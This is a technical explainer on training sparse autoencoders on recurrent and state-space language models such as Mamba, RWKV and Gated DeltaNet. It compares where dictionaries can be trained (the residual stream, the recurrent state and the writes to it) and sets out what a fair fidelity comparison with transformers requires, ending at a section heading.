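# Sparse autoencoders on state-space and recurrent language models

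## What are sparse autoencoders and recurrent language models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model and approximates it as a sum of a few components from a large set. Each component is called a feature, and the whole set is called a dictionary. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal vocabulary or the apostrophe in a contraction.

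A recurrent language model processes text in order and stores what it retains of the earlier text in a fixed-size memory called the recurrent state. Mamba and RWKV are two well-known families of these models. Most large language models have instead been transformers, which keep a separate record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers, and the work on recurrent models is newer and much less extensive.

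Both kinds of model have the same basic structure. Each token enters as a vector, and each layer in turn reads this vector and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, for transformers, as encoding everything the model has computed about the current token up to a given layer. It has 768 entries in both Mamba-130m and Pythia-160m, a transformer of similar size. An "activation" is any such vector at a given token, in the residual stream or elsewhere.

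### Superposition

One way to interpret activations is to take one neuron at a time, collect the text on which it is most active, and look for a common theme. Some neurons have one, but others are active on several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call these polysemantic. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

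The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, when all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two.

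If two feature directions are not at right angles, activity in one looks like weak activity in the other, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so interference seldom causes problems. A negative bias followed by a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) can also erase small amounts of interference. A purely linear network has no such filter, and in the same experiments it never stored more features than it had dimensions.

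These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results would generalise to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in trained language models, so not all neurons are unreadable.

Even without superposition, no single entry of the residual stream would be a special place to look. One could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that computes the same outputs but whose individual entries are all different. Mamba offers a further reason to want a unit other than the neuron. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Universality* that it has hardly any counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's MLPs, the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention.

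### The sparse autoencoder

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, assume that every activation is a weighted sum of a few unknown directions. Finding those directions from a large sample of activations is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, and SAEs are a way to approach it with little compute.

An SAE has one hidden layer. For an activation x with d entries and a dictionary of n features, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the common version as

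z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder, which takes the dot product of the shifted activation with one vector per feature, adds a bias, and sets negative values to zero. The result z holds one activation per feature. The second line is the decoder, which computes the reconstruction x̂ as a sum of the columns of W_dec, weighted by z. Each column is the direction that one feature contributes. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries. Wang and colleagues used 24,576 features for activations with 768 entries.

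With that many features and no further constraint, the network could rebuild x while using thousands of them at once. So the training loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z times a constant λ that the researcher picks. The penalty pushes small activations to zero. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every feature vector, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the vectors longer and the activations smaller, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

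The TopK version drops the penalty, so its loss is the reconstruction error alone. Its encoder computes W_enc (x − b_pre), keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to get it.

A case small enough to do by hand has d = 3 and n = 5. Let the feature directions be

f₁ = (1, 0, 0), f₂ = (−1, 0, 0), f₃ = (0, 1, 0), f₄ = (0, −1, 0), f₅ = (0, 0, 1)

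with the same vectors in encoder and decoder, and b_pre at zero. Features 1 and 2 share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and so do 3 and 4, an arrangement that also turned up in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The activation is x = (2, −0.3, 1). Its dot products with the five directions are 2, −2, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.

With ReLU and no encoder bias, z = (2, 0, 0, 0.3, 1). The reconstruction is perfect and three features are active. With λ = 0.6, this solution has a loss of 0 + 0.6 × 3.3 = 1.98. Adding an encoder bias of −0.3 to every feature gives z = (1.7, 0, 0, 0, 0.7) and x̂ = (1.7, 0, 0.7). The squared error is 0.27 and the penalty is 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44, for a total loss of 1.71, so training favours this second solution. The bias switches off feature 4, as the penalty is meant to do, but it also shrinks features 1 and 5 by 0.3, an unwanted side effect. TopK with k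 = 2 gives z = (2, 0, 0, 0, 1), with a squared error of 0.09 and no shrinkage. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for preferring TopK, and in their experiments TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at equal sparsity.

The same five directions show why superposition needs features to be rare. If features 1 and 2 were both present at strength 2, they would cancel, and no encoder could recover either of them from x.

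Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in Pythia that is active mainly on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the prediction that dropped most was the letter "s", as expected from words like "let's". Other features are harder to interpret. To score many features, the researchers had a language model describe each one and then predict its activations from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Of the first five features in one dictionary, the one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and the one described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. On average, the features scored higher than single entries of the residual stream and several standard decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last.

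### Measuring a dictionary

Four numbers come up in nearly every SAE paper. L0 measures sparsity. It is the average number of features active on a token:

L0 = average over tokens of (number of i with z_i ≠ 0)

In the example above, L0 is 3 for the perfect reconstruction and 2 for the other two. A TopK dictionary has an L0 of k by construction.

The fraction of variance unexplained measures how much of the activation the reconstruction misses:

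FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over tokens, and x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. If the average activation in the toy case were zero, the TopK reconstruction would leave 0.09 / 5.09, or about 1.8 percent, unexplained on that one token, and the L1 reconstruction would leave about 5.3 percent.

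A small error can still destroy the part of the activation that the model uses. Researchers therefore also put x̂ in the place of x, let the model run on, and look at its next-token loss. Loss recovered places the result on a scale between the intact model and a model with that activation set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss_zero − loss_SAE) / (loss_zero − loss_model)

This number overstates how well a reconstruction preserves the model's performance. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0. A reconstruction that brings the loss to 3.9 then scores 90 percent, although a model with a loss of 3.9 is far worse than the intact one. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, with 16 million features, scored 98.2 percent on GPT-4 by this measure. Yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions had a loss no better than that of a model trained with about 10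 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

A dead feature is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, so

dead fraction = (features with z_i = 0 on all of the last 10 million tokens) / n

In the toy dictionary, feature 2 would be dead if the first entry of x never went negative. Dead features waste capacity, and Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features were dead in runs without countermeasures. In their 16-million-feature dictionary, 7 percent were dead after they started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and added a second loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error.

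These numbers don't measure whether the features mean anything. As Gao and colleagues note, a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own feature. It would have an L0 of 1 and no error without explaining anything.

### What a recurrent model does differently

In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens. At each token, the layer computes and stores a key and a value. For a later token, it computes a query, compares it with every stored key, and averages the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. This store, called the KV cache, grows by one entry per token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) describe attention as both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

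A recurrent layer has no such list. It holds a state of fixed size, updates the state at each token, and computes its output from the state. The computation per token stays constant however long the text is, but everything worth retaining has to fit in the state. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the context lists pairs of tokens and the model must later give the partner of one of them. They proved that reliable recall requires the state to grow in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

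### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba is a state space model, a type of model whose recurrence comes from the mathematics of continuous systems. Gu and Dao built it by stacking a single kind of block, with no attention and no separate MLP. Each block processes a token in seven steps.

The block first normalises the residual stream vector, then applies an input projection that multiplies it by two learned matrices. One product is the main path and the other later becomes the gate. Both are twice as wide as the residual stream, so Mamba-130m has 1,536 channels on each path.

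Second, a short convolution. Each channel of the main path mixes its current value with its values at the last few tokens, and a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU follows. The result is x_t. (The letter now stands for the input to the recurrence at token t, where in the SAE equations it stood for any activation.)

Third, the selective state update:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Each channel has its own small state vector h. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, and B_t sets how the new input enters. Earlier state space models used the same values for every token, but in Mamba they depend on the token. The block computes a step size Δ_t from x_t and sets A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned diagonal matrix with negative diagonal entries, so each entry of the old state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The step size also scales B_t. A large Δ_t erases most of the old state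 and writes the new input strongly, while a small one leaves the state nearly unchanged.

Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one number per channel, the update reduces to h_t = (1 − s_t) h_(t−1) + s_t x_t, where h is the state, x is the input, and s_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. If the old state is 4 and the input is 1, an s_t of 0.05 gives a new state of 3.85, and an s_t of 0.95 gives 1.15.

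This dependence on the token is the "selective" part. Gu and Dao tested its effect on a task in which the model must copy certain tokens and skip fillers that appear at random intervals. Inside the Mamba block, a recurrence with constant parameters reached 56.4 percent accuracy, and the selective one reached 99.8 percent.

Fourth, the readout:

y_t = C_t h_t

C_t also depends on the token, so the same state can produce different readouts for different tokens. A path that bypasses the state adds a scaled copy of x_t to the readout.

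Fifth, the block passes the second product from step one through SiLU to get a gate, then multiplies y_t by the gate, entry by entry. The gate depends only on the current token's residual stream, not on this block's state. Sixth, an output projection brings the result back to 768 entries. Seventh, the block adds that vector to the residual stream, and the next block starts.

Information from earlier tokens thus enters through the convolution, which has a short range, and through the state, which can carry it over any range. Each of the seven steps also produces a vector that researchers could train a dictionary on, and which one to choose is less obvious than in a transformer.

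### RWKV, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and hybrids

Later recurrent models keep this outline but change the update. In most of them, the state is a matrix S_t that works as a lookup table. The layer stores a value v_t under a key k_t by adding the outer product k_t v_tᵀ, the matrix of all products of an entry of k_t with an entry of v_t. It looks up a value by multiplying the state by a query q_t. The keys correspond to Mamba's B and the queries to its C. A token's write is its contribution to the state.

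Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) put many of these updates into a common notation in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. In the table, every coefficient with a subscript t depends on the current token, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

| Model | State update | What is particular to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ | One decay number for the whole matrix |
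| RWKV-5 | S_t = Diag(α) S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ | One decay number per row, constant after training |
| RWKV-6 | S_t = Diag(α_t) S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ | One decay number per row, set by the token |
| RWKV-7 | S_t = (Diag(α_t) − (b_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ | Erases along a separate direction κ_t as it writes |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ | Erases what the key already holds, then writes |

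Mamba-2 is the simplest. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes its decay as a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Each earlier token i adds its value v_i to the readout at token t, scaled by the match between q_t and k_i and by all the decay factors in between. The early RWKV models are closely related, but the version Gu and Dao discuss predates the matrix state. They treat it as a ratio of two state space models with constant dynamics.

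Gated DeltaNet can remove the old value stored under a key before it writes a new one. Suppose a key of length 1 already holds the value 5, and the layer now stores 3 under the same key, with no decay. The Mamba-2 rule adds the two values, so a later lookup returns 8. Under the Gated DeltaNet rule with β_t = 1, the layer first subtracts the 5, and the lookup returns 3. RWKV-7 can also erase stored content, along a direction that need not match the key of the new write. Because the state is a matrix, training a dictionary on the state itself, as in *WriteSAE* (2026), requires choosing what shape the dictionary's atoms should have.

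A hybrid model mixes recurrent layers with attention layers, usually in a repeating pattern that the designers fix in advance. Jamba has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model from August 2026, has one for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The attention layers can look up individual tokens exactly, and the recurrent layers carry the rest of the information with constant memory and constant compute per token. A few designs, such as Hymba, place both mechanisms side by side within one layer.

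### Why the architecture matters for SAEs

Shu and colleagues trace this history through GPT-2, Pythia-70m, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which are all transformers. The available tools also focused on transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares Pythia-70m with Mamba-130m. The researchers could download a dictionary for Pythia, but they found no robust public one for Mamba's middle layers and had to train their own.

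Tan and colleagues classified the designs of publicly documented language models and counted 9 hybrids among 25 releases in 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 in 2026 up to late September. These counts overstate the number of recurrent models, since they include models that combine different types of attention and have no recurrent layer. Five models in Tan and colleagues' list of eleven leading open-weight models contain recurrent layers: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three Qwen models. All five use Gated DeltaNet or a close variant, and all eleven keep some form of attention. So the recurrent layers now in wide use are mostly in hybrids, whereas the obvious subject for a controlled comparison is pure Mamba, which Gu and Dao trained with the same tokenizer, dataset and number of tokens as Pythia.

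The way recurrent models store past tokens is also a reason to doubt that the method carries over directly. In a transformer, each entry in the KV cache comes from the residual stream at one earlier token, so a dictionary trained on the residual stream can break down the source of any entry, token by token. A recurrent state is a running sum of the writes from hundreds or thousands of tokens, partly decayed and, in Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, partly erased. A dictionary on the residual stream has access only to what each layer reads out of that sum for the current token.

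## Where in a recurrent model can a dictionary be trained?

Researchers can train a dictionary on any set of numbers that a model computes at every token. A Mamba block computes several such sets, which differ in size and in what a feature would mean. The table gives the sizes for one token in one layer of Mamba-130m, where each of the 1,536 channels has 16 state numbers. *Sparsified State-Space Models are Efficient Highway Networks* (Song, Mo and colleagues, 2025) lists this model's state size as 24k per layer, which matches 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 if k stands for 1,024.

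| Site | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | vector | 768 |
| Input to the state update, after the convolution | vector | 1,536 |
| Gate | vector | 1,536 |
| Layer output | vector | 768 |
| Recurrent state | 1,536 × 16 matrix | 24,576 |
| Write | 1,536 × 16 matrix | 24,576, computed from 1,552 |

### The vectors

The residual stream is the usual choice. Wang and colleagues trained one dictionary after each of Mamba-130m's 24 blocks. A feature in one of these dictionaries shows that some information is available at a given token after that many layers, but not where it came from. The information may come from the token itself, from a neighbouring token through a convolution, or from the state of this layer or any earlier one.

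The input to the state update, x_t, is a more specific place to train a dictionary. In Koren and colleagues' block equations, x_t is the vector that leaves the convolution, and B_t, C_t and the step size Δ_t are each computed from it through a separate learned matrix. So x_t determines what the layer adds to its state, under which key, how much of the old state it keeps, and what it reads out. A researcher could multiply a feature's direction by each matrix to see which of these it influences. But x_t contains nothing from this layer's own state. The convolution covers four tokens, so a feature that is active on one token may describe one of the three before it, and information from any earlier token can only have reached x_t through the layers below.

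The gate is a function of the current residual stream vector alone, so a dictionary trained on it can't find information that the residual stream lacks. It would group that information by its effect on the readout, with each feature representing a set of channels to open or close at the current token. What passes through the gate also depends on the state, so opening the gate on a channel whose readout is zero adds nothing.

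A feature in the layer output shows that the layer contributed something at this token, which a residual stream feature can't show. But it doesn't distinguish between what the layer read from its state and what came directly from x_t along the path that bypasses the state. It also misses anything the current query didn't retrieve or the gate blocked. Researchers have also trained transcoders on whole Mamba blocks to predict this output from the block's input.

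Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, recorded activations from the recurrent part of Mamba-130m's blocks. They call the recorded vector the hidden state, but it has 768 entries, the width of the layer output, whereas the state has 24,576. Their autoencoder also differs from the usual SAE in that it compresses the 768 entries to 230, which a separate dictionary-learning step then describes with 512 components. Multiplying selected entries by 2 or 5 improved scores by an average of 8.27 percent across seven state space models and six benchmarks, so these activations clearly affect behaviour. But in Mamba-130m the selection kept 668 of the 768 entries, so it did little to single out the ones that matter.

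### The state and the write

A feature in the recurrent state would mean that the layer's memory contains something at this point in the text, whether or not it is useful at the current token. None of the vectors provides that information. The drawback is the state's size. One layer's state in Mamba-130m has 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as the residual stream. Wang and colleagues gave their dictionaries 32 features per entry of the activation, for a total that happens to be 24,576 as well. At the same ratio, a dictionary for the flattened state would need 786,432 features of 24,576 numbers each, or about 19 billion decoder weights for one layer of a model with 130 million parameters.

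Gated DeltaNet divides its state into heads, each a separate matrix with its own keys and values. A 128 by 128 head has 16,384 numbers, two-thirds as many as the whole state of a Mamba-130m layer. The 1.3-billion-parameter test models in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) have 16 such heads per layer, or 262,144 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the residual stream. *WriteSAE* keeps the input manageable by training on one head at a time. Covering a large model this way would take many dictionaries, since Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 2,304 recurrent heads (Yao, Xu and colleagues, *STEPQuant*, 2026).

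Besides its state, a Mamba layer stores a few recent inputs for its convolution. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes a decoder that reconstructs the input text from both the state and these stored inputs in a frozen Mamba model. With a window of four tokens, the stored inputs are three vectors of 1,536 numbers per layer. A dictionary trained on the state alone misses them, and in a hybrid model it also misses the whole KV cache.

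In Mamba, the write to the state is an outer product of two vectors: B_t, which has 16 entries, and x_t scaled by the step size, which has 1,536. These 1,552 numbers determine all 24,576 entries of the write. In a 128 by 128 head, a key and a value with 128 entries each determine all 16,384. A feature learned from the write would mean that the model is storing something at that token. Its activations would show exactly when the memory was written, but not whether it lasts or whether any later token reads it.

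The write in Gated DeltaNet can be defined in more than one way. In the earlier example, a key already holds 5 and the layer stores 3 under the same key, with no decay. *WriteSAE* counts the term β_t k_t v_tᵀ, which is 3 here. But the layer also erases the 5, so the net change to the state is −2. If the layer instead stored a value that the key already held, β_t k_t v_tᵀ would be just as large as for a new value, but the net change would be zero. A dictionary of writes would therefore describe the value a token stores, whether or not the key already held it, while a dictionary of net changes would describe how that value differs from what the key held before.

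### Why the state is a difficult site

Neighbouring states are nearly the same, so a dictionary trained on every state in a long document gets much less variety than the token count suggests. Suppose every entry keeps 99 percent of its value at each token and the writes are random and independent. States one token apart then have a correlation of 0.99, and states 100 tokens apart still have a correlation of 0.37. For estimating an average, 1,000 consecutive states are about as informative as five independent ones.

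Song and colleagues looked for this redundancy in Mamba-2.8b by measuring the cosine similarity between adjacent tokens at each layer, averaged over documents from the PG-19 test set. It was high, especially in the upper layers. They argue that each state has to compress all the text so far, so neighbouring states compress almost the same text, and that upper layers encode more global information, which changes slowly. The evidence about states is indirect, because they describe comparing tokens. They also plot the similarities without giving values.

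The pruning method Simba drops tokens from layer to layer until 10 percent remain at the last layer. Without retraining, this cut Mamba-2.8b's computation by about half and lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 63.2 to 62.5 percent. Dropping tokens at random lowered accuracy much more, so some tokens matter a great deal even in a redundant sequence. For dictionary training, the simplest way to reduce redundancy is probably to take a few states from each of many documents.

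A state also mixes many writes. With 99 percent retention per token, a write still has a tenth of its original strength after about 230 tokens. SAEs rely on each activation having only a few active features, which may not hold for a state with hundreds of surviving writes. In *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the rank of a d by d state can't exceed d. The heads of Qwen3-Next, the hybrid they studied, have d = 128, so after at most 128 tokens a new write has to share directions with older ones.

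Even when a state is a simple sum of writes, it doesn't determine which writes produced it. In a 2 by 2 state, for example, storing the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1) under the key (0, 1) produces the identity matrix. So does storing (0.6, 0.8) under (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) under (−0.8, 0.6). A dictionary can resolve this ambiguity only if it is trained on many states and certain writes recur often enough to stand out.

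A result from Koren and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They trained a simplified Mamba on their pair-recall task. Its raw state looked random, but they recovered the table of stored pairs by multiplying the state by matrices built from the model's own weights. However, the model was a single linear layer trained on a synthetic task, and they knew what they were looking for. An SAE has to find the right directions without that knowledge, in a model trained on ordinary text.

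Researchers who record each write as the model runs don't have to unmix anything. Mamba's readout, like Mamba-2's, is a sum over earlier tokens, and Song and colleagues compute each token's share directly:

contribution of i to y_t = C_t (A_t A_(t−1) … A_(i+1)) B_i x_i

The formula is exact for one layer if the decay factors (the A terms) and C_t stay fixed.

C_t also causes the hardest problem, which is that ordinary reconstruction error ignores how the state is read. The rest of the model has access to the state only through readouts, so an error in the state matters only if some later query picks it up. Suppose a state stores 10 under one key and 0.5 under another, orthogonal key. A reconstruction that keeps the 10 and drops the 0.5 leaves only 0.25 percent of the squared norm unexplained, but every lookup of the smaller value returns zero.

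Real states are uneven in this way. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) examined a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet, a predecessor of Gated DeltaNet that has no decay, and confirmed earlier findings that a few directions dominate the state. It shows that when a query points along a weak direction, a small disturbance of the query along a strong one can swamp the result. The analysis concerns errors in the query, but errors in the state can disrupt a weak direction just as easily. Nazari and Rusch could often remove about half of the key and query channels from trained models with only a modest loss in prediction quality. A dictionary trained to rebuild the whole state would use part of its capacity on these removable channels.

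A fuller state is not necessarily a more important one. Sun and colleagues found that some heads in Qwen3-Next are high-rank, meaning their states fill nearly all the directions available to them, while others are low-rank and use very few. The same heads were high-rank or low-rank on ordinary text, code and mathematics. In their tests, the low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning and the high-rank ones were largely redundant.

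The most direct evidence comes from quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits and so introduces small errors. Yao and colleagues show from the update equations that errors of equal size in different rows of a state can change the readout by different amounts. They then scored each row by how heavily readouts weight it, sorted the rows of each head into eight groups, and stored one group at a time with 4 bits per number. Quantizing the higher-scoring groups generally harmed the model's predictions more, although the rounding errors may not have been equally large across groups. Rows also differ in size. In the states they sampled, the largest row was typically about ten times the size of the median row, so a squared-error loss gives it about a hundred times the weight.

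Storing every state number in Qwen3.8-27B in 6 bits cut average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 80.6 to 45.0 percent. The method Yao and colleagues propose uses about 6.4 bits on average and kept accuracy at 80.6 percent. It gives more precision to rows that readouts weight heavily and to heads whose memory decays slowly, but it also adapts to unusually large rows and columns, so the weighting by readout accounts for only part of the gain. Rounding also adds error at every token, whereas a researcher might insert a dictionary's reconstruction just once. Even one insertion can have lasting effects, because an error in a slowly decaying head persists through many later readouts.

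Given these results, a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a state dictionary has kept what the model uses. *WriteSAE* reports that a dictionary for a 4-billion-parameter model had a lower error than its counterpart for a smaller model, even though the larger model's dictionary had atoms that replaced writes no better than chance. A better test is to put the reconstructed state into the model and measure the loss over many later tokens. Weighting the training error by typical readouts may also help, but an average over readouts will undervalue anything the model stores for a long time and reads only once.

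Training on writes avoids the first two problems, because each write comes from one token and doesn't carry over the contents of the previous state. It doesn't avoid the third, because a dictionary could rebuild every write almost perfectly and still lose the small component that a later query depends on.

### Residual stream or state?

The main argument for the residual stream is that it has the same form in every architecture, so researchers can use the same training code and fidelity measures. Wang and colleagues chose SAEs for their comparison of Mamba and Pythia because the method doesn't depend on the architecture. A recurrent state has a different shape in almost every model family, and a transformer has no fixed-size state to compare it with. But the common form doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* uses 64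 features per residual stream dimension for Pythia-70m and 16 for Mamba-130m, and acknowledges the difference as a confound.

A good enough set of dictionaries trained on the residual stream would also cover every memory that influences the output, because anything a layer stores can affect a later prediction only by entering that stream at some later token. The dictionaries would capture each memory at the point where it enters.

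A residual stream dictionary doesn't cover the time between when the model reads a piece of information and when it uses it. Suppose a contract names the buyer on page one and the model needs the name on page nine. In between, the name may be stored in some layer's state and be absent from the residual stream. The dictionary could show the name when the model reads it and again when the model uses it, but not whether the name is still stored on page five, or in which layer. If the model gives the wrong name on page nine, the dictionary might not distinguish a memory that had decayed from one that the query failed to retrieve.

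The same limit applies to interventions. A researcher can add or remove a residual stream feature at any token, but as *WriteSAE* points out, such a feature is a vector and can't directly replace a matrix-shaped write. Changing the stored name on page five requires changing the state.

The residual stream is the better site for explaining a single prediction or comparing Mamba with a transformer, and training a dictionary there takes far less compute. But it is the wrong site for finding out what a model remembers at a given moment, however good the dictionary. Checking whether a model has retained a password or an instruction from earlier in a conversation would require a dictionary trained on the state, or one trained on the writes to the state together with a record of how far each write has decayed.

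## How good are dictionaries trained on Mamba and RWKV compared with transformer ones?

No one appears to have published the measurements needed to answer this question. Researchers have trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Mamba and RWKV much as they do on transformers, and some of the features are easy to interpret. But they haven't reported these dictionaries' L0 or loss recovered, which releases for transformers usually include.

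### The training recipe

Wang and colleagues give the most complete training recipe. They trained one dictionary on the residual stream after each block, for a total of 12 on Pythia-160m and 24 on Mamba-130m. Each dictionary has 24,576 features, a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.0002.

The researchers cut each document off at 1,024 tokens, added a start token, and excluded activations at start and end tokens from the training data. They collected the activations in a buffer and shuffled it at every refill, because activations from the same document tend to be similar.

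The encoder starts as a transposed copy of the decoder, with all biases at zero, and each decoder column starts with a length of √(2 × 768 / 24,576) = 0.25. The reason for this length is that, with random directions, about half of the features (12,288) have a positive dot product with any given activation x. Each of these adds its own column multiplied by that dot product, and on average the sum equals x multiplied by

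12,288 × 0.25² / 768 = 1

An untrained dictionary already reconstructs activations fairly well, but it uses thousands of features to do so. Training has to make it sparse without losing much reconstruction accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained every dictionary using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0008.

Almost none of this had to change for Mamba, since its residual stream has the same form as a transformer's. The main difference is the software that runs the model and records the vectors. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting transformers, now has a *mamba module* that does this for Mamba. AlignmentResearch's *K-Sparse Autoencoders for Mamba*, a library from the research non-profit FAR AI, roughly follows the TopK recipe of Gao and colleagues and trains a dictionary on every layer at once. The example in its instructions still loads Pythia-160m, which is a transformer.

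Wang and colleagues also trained dictionaries on RWKV-169m and on the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia. In further variants, they doubled the width to 49,152 features, replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, and halved and doubled λ. They list no settings specific to Mamba or RWKV.

A drawback of using the same λ for every model is that the effect of the L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations. In the toy example from the first section, where the activation was (2, −0.3, 1) and λ was 0.6, the penalised solution had two active features and left 5.3 percent of the variance unexplained. Doubling every entry keeps the structure of the activation the same, but if λ stays at 0.6, the best solution has three active features and leaves only 1.3 percent unexplained.

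If Mamba's residual stream has larger or smaller values than Pythia's, training with the same sparsity penalty λ will produce dictionaries with different L0 and different fidelity, even if the two streams are equally easy to decompose. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling every activation to length 1 before training. Wang and colleagues do not.

### What a fair comparison needs

Fidelity generally improves as a dictionary gets wider and as more features are active, so a comparison between two models has to control for both. This table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of variance unexplained for two models, A and B.

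| Model | Features | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,288 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| A | 24,576 | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 12,288 | 18 | 12.5 | 9 |
| B | 24,576 | 15 | 10.5 | 7 |

Model B has the lower error whenever width and L0 are equal, but A can appear better when those settings differ. Suppose both dictionaries have an L0 of 64, but A's has 24,576 features and B's has 12,288. A's dictionary then leaves 12 percent unexplained, and B's leaves 12.5 percent. Or suppose both have 24,576 features, but A's has an L0 of 128 and B's has an L0 of 64. A's then leaves 8 percent unexplained, and B's leaves 10.5 percent.

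Matching L0 at a single value isn't enough either, because the two models' curves of reconstruction error against L0 can cross. For example, every activation in one model might consist of one strong component with 80 percent of the squared length and twenty weak ones with 1 percent each, while every activation in the other consists of five components with 20 percent each. If all the components are at right angles and the dictionary has learned them perfectly, an L0 of 1 leaves 20 percent of the squared length unexplained in the first model and 80 percent in the second. An L0 of 5 leaves 16 percent in the first and none in the second. Neither model is easier to decompose in general, and seeing this requires comparing them at several values of L0.

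Mamba-130m and Pythia-160m suit such a test because their residual streams have the same width, so the dictionaries can match both in total features and in features per dimension. The dictionaries in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* match in neither respect. The one for Mamba has 12,288 features and the one for Pythia-70m has 32,768. A smaller dictionary may merge features that a larger one would separate, which is one reason to doubt the paper's suggestion that Mamba's features are more mixed.

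The amount of training data also has to match, and it varies widely between papers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* trains its main dictionaries, on Pythia-70m, with 200,000 tokens, while *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes runs with 300 million and 1 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tokens they used.

Both models should also be given the same text, at the same context length. Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens in all their experiments. That might be too short for a recurrent model, since the dictionary's training data would include no examples of Mamba retrieving something from several hundred tokens back. Layers should be matched by relative depth, so that layer 12 of Mamba, for example, is paired with layer 6 of Pythia. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each model, because a shared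 rate may suit one of them better.

Loss recovered has to be calculated from each model's own intact loss, since Mamba and Pythia don't predict text equally well. It also depends on each model's loss when the activation is set to zero, and this can reverse a ranking too. Suppose two models both have an intact loss of 3.0. Zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12.0 in the first and 9.0 in the second, and the dictionaries' reconstructions raise it to 3.36 and 3.30. Loss recovered is then 96 percent for the first model and 95 percent for the second, although the reconstruction raised the loss more in the first. A comparison should therefore also report how much the reconstruction raises each model's loss.

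Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that current benchmarks on language models are too noisy to tell better SAE designs from worse ones. A small difference between Mamba and Pythia could also be noise, so each setting needs several runs with different random seeds.

### The published figures

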